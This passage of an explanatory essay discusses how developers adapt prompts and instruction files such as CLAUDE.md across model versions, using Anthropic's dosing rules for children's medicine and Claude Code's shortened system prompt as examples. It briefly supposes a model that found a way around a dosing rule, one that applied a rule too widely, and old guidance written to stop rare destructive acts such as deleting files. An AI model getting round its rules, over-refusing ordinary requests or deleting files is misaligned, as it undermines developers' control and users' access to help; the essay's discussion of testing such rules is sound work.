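For questions about children's medicine, however, the same guide has several versions of one rule and tells developers to use the one for their model. All of them tell Claude to take the dose from the product's label, not from memory. One version adds that Claude must not calculate a dose from the child's weight. Another also says that adults who ask about their own medicine should get the standard dose as usual. A third tells Claude to withhold the dose and address the person's distress if they mention a difficult experience.

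Anthropic doesn't explain the differences. It probably added the sentence about adults because one model applied the rule too widely, and the ban on calculating doses because another found a way around it. If so, the versions are a practical example of adapting one conduct rule to the different ways models fail.

Instruction files that stay with a project raise the same issue. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, and coding agents from several companies read a similar file, AGENTS.md. Anthropic advises keeping CLAUDE.md short and using most of it for surprising facts about the code, such as a rule that all type definitions belong in one file. Such facts are true whichever model reads them, but a ban on code comments is useful only if the model writes too many. Instructions that correct a habit are riskier in a shared file because agents with different habits may read it at the same time.

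### What vendor advice can establish

Companies can test their models before release and read records of their own staff using them, so their advice is a good guide to which instructions a developer should test first. It is weaker evidence of how often old instructions do harm, because their guides rarely include the number of cases tested or the size of the effects. Companies also have a commercial interest in upgrades going well, and blaming old prompts is more convenient than admitting that a new model is worse at something.

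The most specific result comes from Claude Code, where Anthropic removed more than 80% of the system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5 with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". This suggests that the new models did not need most of the old text for those tasks, but not that the text had made them worse. Anthropic had written some of the strong guidance to prevent rare disasters, such as deleting files, and coding evaluations might not reveal a small increase in such behavior.

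Old prompts can also cause problems unrelated to the change of model. Anthropic found individual requests to Claude that contained both an instruction to leave documentation as appropriate and an instruction not to add comments. Removing such a contradiction could help the old model as much as the new one.

A developer could separate these explanations by running both the old and new models with the full prompt and with the shortened one. If the shorter prompt helped the new model and hurt the old one, the deleted instructions were specific to the old model. If it helped both, they were bad instructions. For rules about conduct, the test cases would have to include situations where the old model misbehaved and similar ones where it was right to go ahead, since a rule can make a model too permissive or too cautious.
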